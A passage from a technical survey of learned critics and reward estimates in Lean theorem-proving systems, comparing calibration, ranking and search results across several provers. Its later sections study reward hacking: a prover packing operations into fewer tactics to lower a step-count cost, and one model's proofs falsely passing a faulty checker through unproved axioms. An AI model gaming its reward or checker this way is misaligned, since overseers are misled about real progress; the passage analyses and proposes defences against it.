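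The judge checks much the same things as LEAP's reviewer, but its mistakes last longer. If it wrongly accepts an outline, training makes the outline model more likely to write similar outlines for other problems. Wrong rejections also affect training. Suppose the judge calls a true lemma false 5% of the time, independently for each lemma. An outline with three true lemmas passes this check 86% of the time, and one with ten passes only 60%. Training would then favour outlines with fewer, harder lemmas, down to the minimum of three.

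That minimum rules out an outline that restates the theorem as a single lemma. Only the judge's assessment of difficulty guards against an outline with two easy lemmas and one that is as hard as the theorem.

The complete system solved 580 of the 660 PutnamBench problems, while the model that proves lemmas solved 359 on its own. The complete system also writes ordinary proofs first and can divide unproved lemmas again, so the difference does not measure the value of the learned reward. A direct test would compare outline models trained with and without the judge's score.

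When the system attempts a new theorem, the judge's estimate is no longer final. The prover tries to prove or disprove each lemma in Lean, and if it disproves one, the system revises the outline. If it finds neither a proof nor a disproof, the system writes a new outline for that lemma, and it can repeat this until it reaches its depth limit. A lemma still open at that point has no verdict from Lean, and the outline model that proposed it learned from the judge what a good lemma looks like.

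## How accurate the estimates are

Lean may never settle a lemma that a judge accepted or a goal that a critic rated 0.7, so anyone who relies on these estimates needs to know how good they are. Three standards apply. A critic is calibrated if its scores match success rates, so that the search proves 70% of the goals rated 0.7. It ranks well if provable goals usually score higher than the rest. It is useful if the prover proves more theorems with it than without it, using the same total computation.

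### Meeting one standard and failing another

Suppose a prover faces 100 goals, 50 each of two kinds. With a full search on each goal, it would prove 40 of the first kind and 10 of the second. The table compares three critics. The last column gives the chance that a proved goal scores higher than an unproved one, counting a tie as half.

| Critic | Score for first kind | Score for second kind | Calibrated | Ranking |
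|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes | 50% |
| B | 0.2 | 0.05 | No | 80% |
| C | 0.8 | 0.2 | Yes | 80% |

Critic A is perfectly calibrated but gives every goal the same score. Critic B ranks goals as well as C does, but its scores are a quarter of what they should be. If the prover has time for only 50 goals, it proves 40 with B or C and about 25 with A. But B would do harm in a system like *VERITAS*, which shortens the search for goals scored below 0.1, because a fifth of the goals that B scores at 0.05 are provable.

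Even critic C may not improve the proof search. If the policy's own probabilities already rank the first kind of goal higher, the prover proves the same 40 goals without C and with less computation. If all the goals of the first kind come from one theorem and all those of the second kind from another, C gives every goal in a given search the same score. It can then help to choose a theorem but can't guide the search for its proof.

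### Why calibration is hard to test

The usual test of calibration is a reliability diagram, which sorts predictions into bands and plots the success rate in each band against the prediction. In *CALIBER* (2026), which studies language models' confidence in their answers, points on the diagonal show perfect calibration and points below it show overconfidence. On questions that the models mostly get wrong, calibration and the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones can conflict. Proof search on hard problems is similar. If a prover proves 2% of its goals, a critic that rates everything 0.02 is calibrated but provides no guidance for the search.

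Published reliability diagrams for a prover's critic are hard to find, but the solve counts in *VERITAS* can serve as a rough one. With both of its language models, the search solved 82% of the theorems that the critic rated between 0.3 and 0.6, and about half of those it rated between 0.1 and 0.3, so the critic was underconfident in the middle of its range. But each band holds only 11 to 18 theorems, so every rate is uncertain by 10 to 15 percentage points.

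Whether a search proves a goal depends on the policy and the remaining budget as well as on the goal itself. *HunyuanProver* (2024) defines one of its critics relative to a particular policy, and *Why Agentic Theorem Prover Works* defines a separate value for each remaining number of steps. GPT-f and HyperTree Proof Search give their critics the goal but not the remaining budget, so a goal gets the same score in searches with very different chances of success.

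Ordinary search logs add a bias of their own, because low-rated goals get less effort and so fail more often.

### A fair test

A fair test would use goals from theorems that neither network trained on. The tester should draw them at random from the goals that searches produce, including those rated near zero, and give each the same budget and the same frozen policy. Each search should order its subgoals without the critic, or the critic's ratings would influence the results. If the critic is meant to predict a search that it guides, it can stay in the search, but the budgets must still be equal.

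With 100 goals in a band and a true rate of 0.7, the measured rate has a standard error of about five percentage points. Goals from the same theorem tend to succeed or fail together, so the goals should come from many theorems.

Retrying the failed goals with larger budgets, and trying to disprove them, shows what the critic's score estimates. Suppose the prover proves 55 of 100 goals rated 0.7 with the standard budget. Retrying the failures raises the total to 68 with ten times the budget and 73 with a hundred times. The prover then disproves 12 of the remaining 27. The score of 0.7 was too high as an estimate of success with the standard budget and about right for ten times that budget. It was too low as an estimate of provability, because between 73 and 88 of the goals are provable.

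The disproofs also make it possible to test the critic's ranking using only certain labels, by counting how often a proved goal scores higher than a disproved one. This test covers only goals that some search could settle, and false goals with small counterexamples may be the easiest for a critic to recognise. Testing whether the critic is useful requires a separate experiment that runs the same prover with and without it and counts the critic's computation as part of the budget.

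### Better ranking, fewer proofs

*Predicting the Next State Is Not Enough* (Choudhary, 2026) compared a learned ranking with its effect on search. A fixed network proposes up to 64 tactics for a goal, Lean runs them, and a scoring model orders the unfinished goals that result. Every version used the same tactic generator, theorems, and limits of 512 tactic checks and 120 seconds per theorem.

Choudhary trained the main scoring model on about 251,000 recorded steps from Lean's library, without labels for success or proof length. The model is a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which takes a goal and a tactic and predicts a numerical representation of the goal that Lean will return. A step's score is the cosine similarity between the predicted and actual representations, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. A partial proof's priority is the sum of its steps' scores,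 and the search keeps the eight partial proofs with the highest priority. For comparison, Choudhary trained the same network with InfoNCE, which teaches it to pick the true next goal out of a batch.

In the ranking test, the model had to find the goal that followed a given tactic among 16 other goals from the same theorem. JEPA succeeded 50.2% of the time, InfoNCE 31.6%, and an untrained copy 7.1%, close to the 5.9% expected from guessing. When the alternatives were 64 goals from other theorems, InfoNCE did slightly better than JEPA, with 81.1% against 78.4%. In the proof searches, the models ranked in a different order from either of these comparisons.

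| Search order | Theorems proved, out of 987 | Tactic checks per theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Tactic generator's own probabilities | 308 | 349.9 |
| Fewest open goals, then shortest text | 304 | 353.0 |
| Untrained model | 303.7 | 351.0 |
| InfoNCE | 289.7 | 359.9 |
| JEPA | 282.3 | 363.5 |

The last three rows are averages over three training runs. Ordering with JEPA proved about 26 fewer theorems than keeping the generator's own order, a loss of 2.6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 3.7). The untrained model takes just as long to run but lost only about four theorems, so JEPA did worse because of the ordering it learned, not the time spent scoring.

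A likely reason is that a predictable step may not be useful. Swapping a + b for b + a, for example, has an entirely predictable effect but leaves just as much to prove. Choudhary considers this explanation plausible but can't separate it from the effect of training the model on steps from the library and then using it to score steps from the tactic generator. Adding up scores may also have given each version a different preference for depth. The experiment used one small model, one tactic generator and one split of the data, and Choudhary limits the conclusion to one-step prediction under those conditions. The result isn't evidence against critics trained on proofs and failures, but it does show that a model can do well on a ranking test and still make the search worse if the test doesn't measure which goal is closer to a proof.

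### InternLM2.5-StepProver's critic

InternLM2.5-StepProver, a Lean prover with 7 billion parameters, has a critic that learned from finished proofs. In *InternLM2.5-StepProver*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2024) report that ordering goals by the policy's probabilities seldom led to deep proofs, so they trained a separate critic with 1.8 billion parameters on pairs of goals. In some pairs, both goals lie on the path to a proof, and the one nearer the end should score higher. In the others, a goal on the path should score higher than one that a different tactic produced at the same point and that did not lead to a proof.

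The critic chose correctly on 78.0% of 6,510 pairs from miniF2F's test problems. Every pair comes from a search that found a proof, so this figure does not cover problems the prover failed to solve. Some labels may also be wrong, because a sibling can have a short proof that the search never reached. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no stable metric for critics, which made it hard to improve theirs.

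They also compared solve rates on the miniF2F test problems. One version used only best-first search, which expands the goal whose tactics have the highest average log-probability. The other used best-first search for half its passes and the critic for the rest. Each pass was a whole search, with up to 600 expansions and 32 tactics per expansion.

| Passes per problem | Best-first only | Half best-first, half critic-guided |
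|---|---|---|
| 4 | 52.6% | 58.5% |
| 16 | 57.3% | 62.5% |
| 64 | 59.2% | 63.8% |
| 256 | 59.4% | 65.9% |

With 16 passes, the mixed search solved more problems than best-first search with 256. At 256 passes, it solved about 16 more of the 244 problems. Both searches use the same policy, so this is some of the better evidence that a critic can help. However, the budget excludes the critic's computation, and there is no result for critic-guided search alone. Two different search orders may find different proofs even if neither is better, so some of the gain could come from mixing them rather than from the critic.

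Wu and colleagues also used the critic to choose which statements to keep working on. Their training collection, Lean-Workbook-Plus, has about 82,000 statements. The project proved or disproved 17% of them and spent only 1.5% of its 21,364 CPU-days on those. In later searches, the critic scored every statement still unproved, and the prover continued with the top half. A cut of this kind was sensible, but the critic had been trained only on comparisons within a single theorem, and the paper gives no success rate for the rejected half.

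In the master's thesis *Analysis of artificial neural networks for solving reasoning tasks*, Sadi (2026) added a different critic to the same prover. The first version used the policy network's internal state and rated nearly every goal close to 1.0. Sadi concludes that this internal state carries no information about whether a goal is solvable. But the training examples may have contributed, because a simpler critic also averaged 0.966 when its negative examples were artificially corrupted goals instead of goals from failed searches.

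The simpler critic uses seven yes-or-no features, such as whether the goal contains an equation or an inequality. It can give at most 128 scores, and it must give the false n + k ≤ n the same score as the true n ≤ n + k. With this critic, the prover solved 51.9% of 1,000 library theorems, up from 45.7%. But Sadi also raised the time limit, the number of tactics per goal and the sampling temperature, which makes the proposed tactics more varied. The critic removed only 640 branches across the 1,000 searches, while the number of searches that ran out of goals to expand fell from 324 to 184. The more varied tactics therefore probably account for much of the gain, although the critic's scores also changed the search order.

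### Strong provers without a critic

Xin, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *BFS-Prover*, challenge the view that large-scale provers need a critic. Their prover uses best-first search with the score

score = (sum of log p over the tactics so far) / L^α

where p is the policy's probability for a tactic, L is the number of tactics so far, and α is a setting between 0 and 1. With α = 0, a goal reached through four tactics of probability 0.5 scores −2.77 and waits behind a goal reached through one tactic of probability 0.2, which scores −1.61. With α = 0.5, the deeper goal scores −1.39 and comes first. This setting addresses the same bias against deep proofs that led Wu and colleagues to train a critic.

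The table compares results on the miniF2F test problems. The budget is the maximum number of tactics the policy can propose per problem. It again leaves out the critic's computation.

| Prover | Critic | Tactic budget | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2.5-StepProver, best-first | No | 4.9 million | 59.4% |
| InternLM2.5-StepProver, mixed | In half of the passes | 4.9 million | 65.9% |
| HunyuanProver | Yes | 1.9 million | 68.4% |
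| BFS-Prover, 64 passes | No | 77,000 | 65.0% |
| BFS-Prover, 2,048 passes | No | 2.5 million | 70.8% |

BFS-Prover beat both critic-guided provers, but their policies started from different models and trained on different data. Such differences can matter a lot, since BFS-Prover solved 65.0% with one sixty-fourth of the budget that InternLM2.5-StepProver's best-first search used to solve 59.4%, and neither used a critic. A critic might have raised BFS-Prover's results further. The paper lists work on value functions among its contributions but reports no version of the prover with a critic.

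Xin and colleagues tested one component separately, a final round of training that makes the policy less likely to propose tactics that Lean rejects. With 2,048 passes, it raised the solve rate from 70.4% to 70.8%, or about one problem. Pooling the proofs from searches with three values of α raised the rate to 72.95%. That gain came from extra searching as well as variety, but it supports the suspicion that mixing search orders explains part of InternLM2.5-StepProver's improvement.

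Adding a critic doubles the number of network calls, because each expansion needs both the policy and the critic, but the amount of computation increases by much less. Producing a score takes far less computation than generating a tactic, and InternLM2.5-StepProver's critic is only about a quarter of the size of its policy.

BFS-Prover-V2 solved 82.4% with 7 billion parameters and 86.1% with 32 billion, again without a trained critic. Xin, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Multi-Turn Off-Policy RL and Multi-Agent Tree Search*, trained it on about 3 million formal statements and left out tactics to which the policy already gave a very high or very low probability. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as a planner, the larger version solved 95.1%. The planner splits a theorem into subgoals and revises the plan when the prover gets stuck, so it does some of a critic's work without scoring goals. All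 three figures combine results from an unstated number of searches, so they can't be compared at equal computation.

Comparisons within a single prover are better evidence, but their results are mixed. Critics helped GPT-f, InternLM2.5-StepProver and, with soft targets, the prover of Lample and colleagues, but Reap solved almost as many problems with its critic switched off. A critic may help less when the policy is stronger. Wang and colleagues found that during Reap's reinforcement learning, the average proof of the same problems shrank from 21.7 tactics to 5.2, partly because individual tactics came to contain more operations. Critics may still help on problems that need long searches, but much less is known about their accuracy on those problems.

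### Problems harder than the training set

Polu and colleagues found that a critic trained on library theorems transferred poorly to competition problems. InternLM2.5-StepProver's mixed search solved 27.0% of ProofNet and six of 640 Putnam problems. Wu and colleagues lacked the computing resources to run best-first search alone on these benchmarks, so we can't tell from the solve rates what the critic contributed. But critic-guided search found more of the long proofs on ProofNet, which suggests at least some of the critic's guidance transferred.

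A stronger prover could test the estimates more directly by attempting statements that an older one failed to prove. InternLM2.5-StepProver's critic divided the unproved statements in Lean-Workbook-Plus into a half worth pursuing and a half to abandon. If a newer prover attempted a random sample from each half with the same budget, the two success rates would show whether the critic's scores were informative about problems its own prover could not solve.

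## How search and training exploit errors in the estimates

A search acts mainly on a critic's highest scores, so the critic's average error is a poor guide to the errors that matter. Some of those scores are high only by mistake, so the goals that the search tries first tend to be worse than their scores indicate. Training can add to the problem, because a prover rewarded for a low predicted cost or a high score may learn to produce proofs that do well on that measure but are no better otherwise.

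### The top-rated goal is usually overrated

Suppose a search has 32 open goals, as GPT-f might have if each of its 32 sampled tactics left one subgoal. Every goal has a true chance of 0.10 of being proved. The critic's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.10, so they are right on average. But the largest of 32 such errors averages about 2.07 standard deviations, and the highest estimate therefore averages

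0.10 + 2.07 · 0.10 ≈ 0.31

The goal with that estimate still has a true chance of 0.10. Auctions have the same problem, known as the winner's curse, because the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize. The overestimate grows with the number of goals. The highest estimate would average 0.24 with 8 goals and 0.42 with 1,000.

All 32 goals in this example are equally good, so it does not matter which one the prover chooses. The inflated score causes harm when the prover compares it with something else. For example, a rule that abandons a theorem once its best goal scores below 0.2 would almost never apply here, although every goal's true chance is 0.1. The errors can also hide a better goal. If one of the 32 had a true chance of 0.30, it would get the highest estimate slightly less than half the time.

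Selection is most damaging when the critic's errors are larger for some goals than for others, because the search then tends to favor the goals with the least accurate estimates. Suppose that 16 goals resemble the training data, and each has a true chance of 0.15 of being proved and an estimate with a standard error of 0.05. Another 16 look unfamiliar, with true chances of 0.05 and standard errors of 0.15. The highest estimate averages 0.24 among the familiar goals and 0.31 among the unfamiliar ones, so the search will usually pick an unfamiliar goal, even though it is only a third as likely to be proved.

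One correction is to pull each estimate toward the average, more strongly where errors are larger. If true chances vary around 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the critic's errors have a standard deviation of 0.10, then an estimate of 0.31 should be lowered to about 0.14. With errors of 0.15, it should be lowered to about 0.12. It is hard to know how large the errors are on goals unlike any in the critic's training data.

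### What more visits can correct

Further visits reduce the overrating if they bring new evidence. In HyperTree Proof Search, a tactic's value is an average over its visits. If the first visit returns the inflated 0.31 and later ones return the true 0.10, the average falls to about 0.2 after one more visit and 0.12 after nine more. The second-highest of the 32 estimates is about 0.26 on average, so a search that always followed the highest average would typically switch goals after one extra visit and waste only a little of its budget on each overrated goal.

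This assumes that the later errors are independent of the first, which is often untrue. A critic that overrates a false inequality will probably also overrate the equivalent inequalities that tactics derive from it. The search cannot prove any of them, and it may not run out of tactics, because there is usually another valid way to rewrite an inequality. Each visit then produces another estimate near 0.31 instead of a verdict, so the average stays about the same until the budget runs out.

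If the overrated goal is false, the most direct remedy is to try to disprove it. The best candidates are goals with many visits and no verdict, since they use the most computation. Trying to disprove a goal doesn't help if it is true but too hard for the prover.

GPT-f began each attempt from an empty tree and sampled new tactics, so a bad sample in one attempt did not affect the next. Restarting does not correct the critic's errors, however, because the same critic gives the same goal the same score every time. Retraining the critic between searches can correct an overrated goal, because the search visits the goal often, fails to prove it and adds it to the training data as a failure. Underrated goals get no such correction, since a low score can keep the search from exploring a goal enough to prove it, and the lack of a proof then appears to confirm the score.

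### Adding Lean's verdicts to the critic's score

Another defence is to mix real checks into the signal that guides the search. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (Vamshi and Yang, 2026) describes a search over proof plans in ordinary language. A language model proposes the next step of a plan, rates that step from 0 to 100, and writes complete Lean proofs that follow the plan. The reward for a step is its rating, scaled to between 0 and 1, plus the share of those proofs that Lean accepts.

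They compared this reward with the critic's rating alone and also ran the same provers without search. The table shows the share of miniF2F test problems solved, averaged over five runs.

| Prover and attempts per problem | Independent attempts | Search, critic only | Search, critic and Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, 32 | 75.2% | 73.7% | 77.1% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, 64 | 76.3% | 74.2% | 79.3% |
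| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, 32 | 82.4% | 81.6% | 84.2% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, 64 | 83.3% | 82.5% | 85.6% |

The comparison is weak evidence for mixing Lean's verdicts with the critic's scores in the reward. The search did worse than no search when it followed only its critic, and better than no search when Lean's verdicts were added. But each attempt is a complete proof of the theorem, so the first proof that Lean accepts already solves the problem. Until then, Lean's part of the reward is zero for every plan and cannot change the order of the search. Some other difference between the two versions probably produced much of the gain.

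The critic's rating was already an average of five readings. In the example with 32 goals, five independent readings would cut the standard error from 0.10 to 0.045 and the highest estimate from 0.31 to 0.19, but averaging cannot remove a mistake the model makes in all five readings. A critic based on another model might make different mistakes, but the results were mixed. With 32 attempts, Goedel's score rose from 84.2% to 86.1% with DeepSeek's prover as the critic, but fell to 82.7% with a third prover, Kimina.

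Real checks are more useful during a search if they measure partial progress. A search that proves lemmas one at a time can replace the prediction for each lemma with a result as soon as it finishes that lemma.

### When an untried plan always looks better

*LEVER* describes a search of this kind, which compares predictions directly with real results. To expand a goal, a language model writes a decomposition, a Lean proof that may rely on lemmas still to be proved. Each goal also has a placeholder for a decomposition the model has not yet written, with a predicted score, where lower is better. The search follows the option with the lowest score. If the placeholder's score is lower than that of every real decomposition by a set factor, the search prompts the model for a new one, which the paper calls a redraw.

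This explains why the graphs grew huge when the search looked for proofs with few outside references and scored every open goal at zero. Suppose any proof of a lemma needs about six such references. A finished proof then scores about six while the placeholder still scores zero, so the search discards the finished proof and looks for another. Requiring the placeholder's score to be lower by a set factor doesn't help, because any multiple of zero is still zero. Each new decomposition also adds open goals that start at zero, so the graph grows deeper as well as wider.

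AO\*, the classical algorithm that *LEVER* adapts, finds the lowest-cost solution if it never overestimates a cost. Optimistic estimates are safe there because each goal has a fixed set of decompositions and real costs eventually replace the estimates. But a language model can always write another decomposition, so the search always has another untested estimate to prefer.

Giving every open goal a constant score of four references provides a natural stopping point for the comparison. The required factor for this measure is 1.72, so before any further correction, a decomposition with six references (1.5 times four) is kept, while one with eight (twice four) triggers a redraw.

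A language model reads the open goal and predicts its cost and proof length by picking one of seven ranges for each. The cost ranges run from under $0.016 to over $0.512. On 64 goals held out for testing, the model picked the right cost range 34% of the time and came within one range 75% of the time. Its cost predictions were too low by an average factor of 1.53. The underestimate is probably larger for plans that a search selects because their predicted cost is low.

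Real results then correct the predictions. If V₀ is the first estimate and v₁, …, v_k are the values of k decompositions already written for the goal, the new estimate V satisfies

log V = (n · log V₀ + log v₁ + … + log v_k) / (n + k)

where n is the weight of the prediction, measured in decompositions. For proof length n is 0.32, so one real result counts about three times as much as the prediction. The search deliberately starts from a fifth of the predicted length to encourage it to look for shorter proofs. After one decomposition of exactly the predicted length, the formula raises the estimate to 68% of that length. A redraw must promise an improvement by a factor of 1.50, and this one promises only 1.48, so the search keeps what it has. The optimism is limited, and a single real result is nearly enough to cancel it.

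*LEVER* also counts a failed attempt as evidence, even though the attempt yields no cost to average. Each failure multiplies the goal's predicted cost by about 1.85, so five failures raise it from $0.10 to about $2.16. An unresolved goal therefore gradually becomes less attractive, and no one has to declare it false.

On 80 PutnamBench problems with a budget of $3 each, the system solved 96.3% at an average cost of $0.95. An agent from NearAI, which used the same language model but kept the whole proof in one long conversation, solved 80.0% at $1.44. These average costs, which imply a saving of 34%, assume that both systems reuse stored text at the same rate. Based on what the runs actually cost, the saving was 16%.

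Most of the saving comes from shorter conversations, since the new system read less than half as much text. It rarely rejected a decomposition because of a prediction alone. On one problem where it did, it rejected a decomposition predicted to cost $1.54 and chose one predicted to cost $0.91, but the whole run cost $1.75. That total includes planning and writing the rejected decomposition, and nobody knows what the run would have cost if the system had kept it.

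Searching for proofs with fewer outside references reduced those references by 42% on 20 problems, compared with 33% when NearAI's agent rewrote its finished proofs. The constant score contains no information about individual goals, so the improvement must come from real counts, new attempts and the instructions given to the model. Rewriting reduced proof length by 31%, compared with 21% for search.

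A prover can also exploit a measure of proof quality. It could lower the count of outside references by proving an outside theorem again as a local lemma instead of citing it, which would not make the argument any purer. *LEVER* reports that lemmas about outside subjects rose only from 10.1 to 11.2 per proof, and that counting each of them as an outside reference changed the average improvement by less than one percentage point. The proofs became 10% longer than NearAI's, compared with 4% when the search ignored outside references.

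### Overconfidence on the training theorems

GPT-f's developers found that overfitting, in which a network memorises its training examples, usually did not hurt performance on new theorems and sometimes helped, but it badly hurt repeated rounds of search and retraining. The developers suggested that the model's predictions on the training theorems became too optimistic, which weakened exploration.

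The difference between one round and several makes sense because the searches that produce new training data run on the training theorems. A network that has memorised their proofs is most confident on the same theorems where the search has to find something new. If the network gives a remembered tactic a probability of 0.99, the chance that all 32 samples for a goal are that tactic is 0.99³², or about 72%. At a probability of 0.6, about 13 of the 32 samples would be other tactics. With less variety, the search visits fewer unfamiliar goals, and the next critic has fewer failures to learn from.

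This remains a hypothesis because the same network proposed tactics and rated goals, and no experiment separated overconfidence in its tactics from overconfidence in its ratings. The remedy was to stop training when the error on held-out data stopped falling. The critic's held-out data came from searches on the validation theorems, so it included the kinds of goals that searches produce.

### Fewer tactics with more work in each

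Reap's training targets count every tactic as one step, but a single Lean tactic can combine several operations or contain a whole small proof. A prover can therefore lower the step count by packing more into each tactic. Wang and colleagues found that their model increasingly did this in the later stages of training.

The first three rows of the table cover proofs of the 151 miniF2F problems that the model could solve at all three points. The last two rows cover every search on the full set of 244 problems.

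| Measure | Before reinforcement learning | After stage 4 | After stage 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactics per proof, average | 21.7 | 11.2 | 5.2 |
| Named operations per tactic, average | 1.38 | 1.38 | 2.80 |
| Characters per tactic, median | 19 | 23 | 66 |
| Tactics run in Lean | 24.57 million | 18.01 million | 5.99 million |
| Total Lean running time | 699 hours | 1,067 hours | 805 hours |

Multiplying the first two rows gives a rough count of the operations in a proof, which is 30 before reinforcement learning and 15 after both stage 4 and stage 5. The proofs therefore became simpler by stage 4. The drop in the number of tactics between stages 4 and 5, from 11.2 to 5.2, seems to come almost entirely from packing about the same number of operations into fewer tactics.

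The running times are consistent with this. Between stages 4 and 5, the number of tactics run in Lean fell by two thirds, but the time Lean spent on them fell by only a quarter. The average tactic took 0.10 seconds before reinforcement learning, 0.21 after stage 4 and 0.48 after stage 5. Lean also accepted a smaller share of tactics, 61% after stage 4 and 35% after stage 5.

The unit cost probably isn't the only reason tactics grew longer. Reap limits each search by its number of passes, not by time, so even without a critic, a prover that does more in each tactic can get further before the limit. The median tactic tried in Lean had already grown from 29 characters to 79 by the ninth batch after the first of stage 5. The rule that keeps only the two lowest-cost proofs per theorem took effect in the thirteenth, so it can't have started the trend.

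The change is only partly a fault. Stage 5 added four solved problems and lost none, and some of the longer tactics introduce useful intermediate results. Wang and colleagues say that packed tactics may lower the apparent cost without reducing the computation, and can slow the search. They suggest including running time, the amount of generated text or a finer measure of complexity in the cost.

Measuring time instead of steps would remove the advantage of packing many tactics into one. Twenty simple tactics at 12 milliseconds each take 240 milliseconds, and one combined tactic might take 300. The simple tactics count as 20 steps instead of one, but they would take a fifth less time. Time has drawbacks as a target, though, because it depends on the machine and on what else is running.

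### What the kernel's final check protects

Every proof in the table above is correct, regardless of how the model combined its tactics. A wrong estimate cannot make a false theorem count as proved if the kernel and the procedure around it work properly.

The check must cover the finished proof, not just the search's own records. Wang and colleagues note that a theorem marked as solved in Reap's tree may still have obligations that a tactic postponed. Reap therefore returns to the original statement, replays the chosen tactics and submits the result to Lean's ordinary checks. *LEVER* likewise assembles its lemmas into one file and accepts the file only if it uses no axioms beyond Lean's standard ones.

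The kernel checks only the proofs that a search finds, so it cannot correct a decision to stop looking. In *LEVER*, the language model may label a lemma false and give an informal reason. The search then assigns the lemma an infinite cost and passes the claim that it is false to later attempts at the parent goal. If the label is wrong, a provable lemma gets no more of the budget, and the kernel does not reveal the mistake. A lemma whose cost is overestimated but finite may still be chosen when others fail, whereas one with infinite cost will not. Requiring a formal disproof would prevent this error. *LEVER* leaves such disproofs out for simplicity and notes that they can turn into long searches.

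In training, similarly, the kernel guarantees that each proof is valid, but not that the proofs are a fair sample of good ones. If a critic steers every search toward one style of argument, the policy will train mostly on that style. Reap's packed tactics passed every check but still changed what the next model learned.

When an estimate is itself the reward, as with learned Lean evaluators, the kernel no longer protects training from the estimate's errors. If Lean still checks the final results, those errors lead to a weaker prover rather than false theorems. Mixing real verdicts into the reward limits the damage.

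### When the acceptance itself is wrong

A prover can also exploit faults in the software that decides whether a proof passes. For every proof that their test software had accepted, Vamshi and Yang used Lean to list the axioms the theorem depended on. This list shows whether any part of the proof is still an unproved assumption. On PutnamBench, many of the accepted proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B failed this check.

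| Method and attempts per problem | Problems counted as solved, out of 659 | Left after the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts, 32 | 13 | 9 |
| Independent attempts, 128 | 18 | 10 |
| Search, 32 | 27 | 16 |
| Search, 128 | 44 | 25 |

The false acceptances exaggerated the benefits of both extra computation and the search. After the audit, the gain from increasing independent attempts from 32 to 128 fell from five problems to one. With 32 attempts, the search's lead over independent attempts fell from 14 problems to seven.

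Vamshi and Yang do not attribute the bad proofs to the search, and their results support this. With 128 attempts, the audit removed 44% of the successes from independent attempts and 43% of those from the search. The search produced more bad proofs but also more good ones. DeepSeek's developers had already reported this behaviour in the model, and the audit found nothing similar in the other two provers.

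Lean's record of the axioms was enough to expose these proofs, so the error lay in the procedure that turned Lean's response into a pass. The audit detects unproved assumptions in a theorem's dependencies, but it relies on Lean to list them correctly and does not independently check the mathematics.

Custom environments need more caution than established proof assistants. Lample and colleagues built Equations for their own experiments, so a proof there is only as reliable as the rules they wrote. If such a system accepted even one false equation between numbers, ordinary algebra could turn it into 0 = 1 and then into any other equation. A prover that learned to use the fault would solve more and more problems, which would look like improving skill. Translating a sample of the proofs into Lean and checking them there would be a good test, because two separately written checkers are unlikely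 to share the same fault.

The timing of an audit also matters. In the search by Vamshi and Yang, a falsely accepted proof raised the reward of the plan that led to it, so the search was more likely to return to that plan. Removing the proof from the final count did not recover the attempts used on the plan. Reap runs replay and final verification before adding a proof to the training data, so the next model does not train on proofs that fail these checks.
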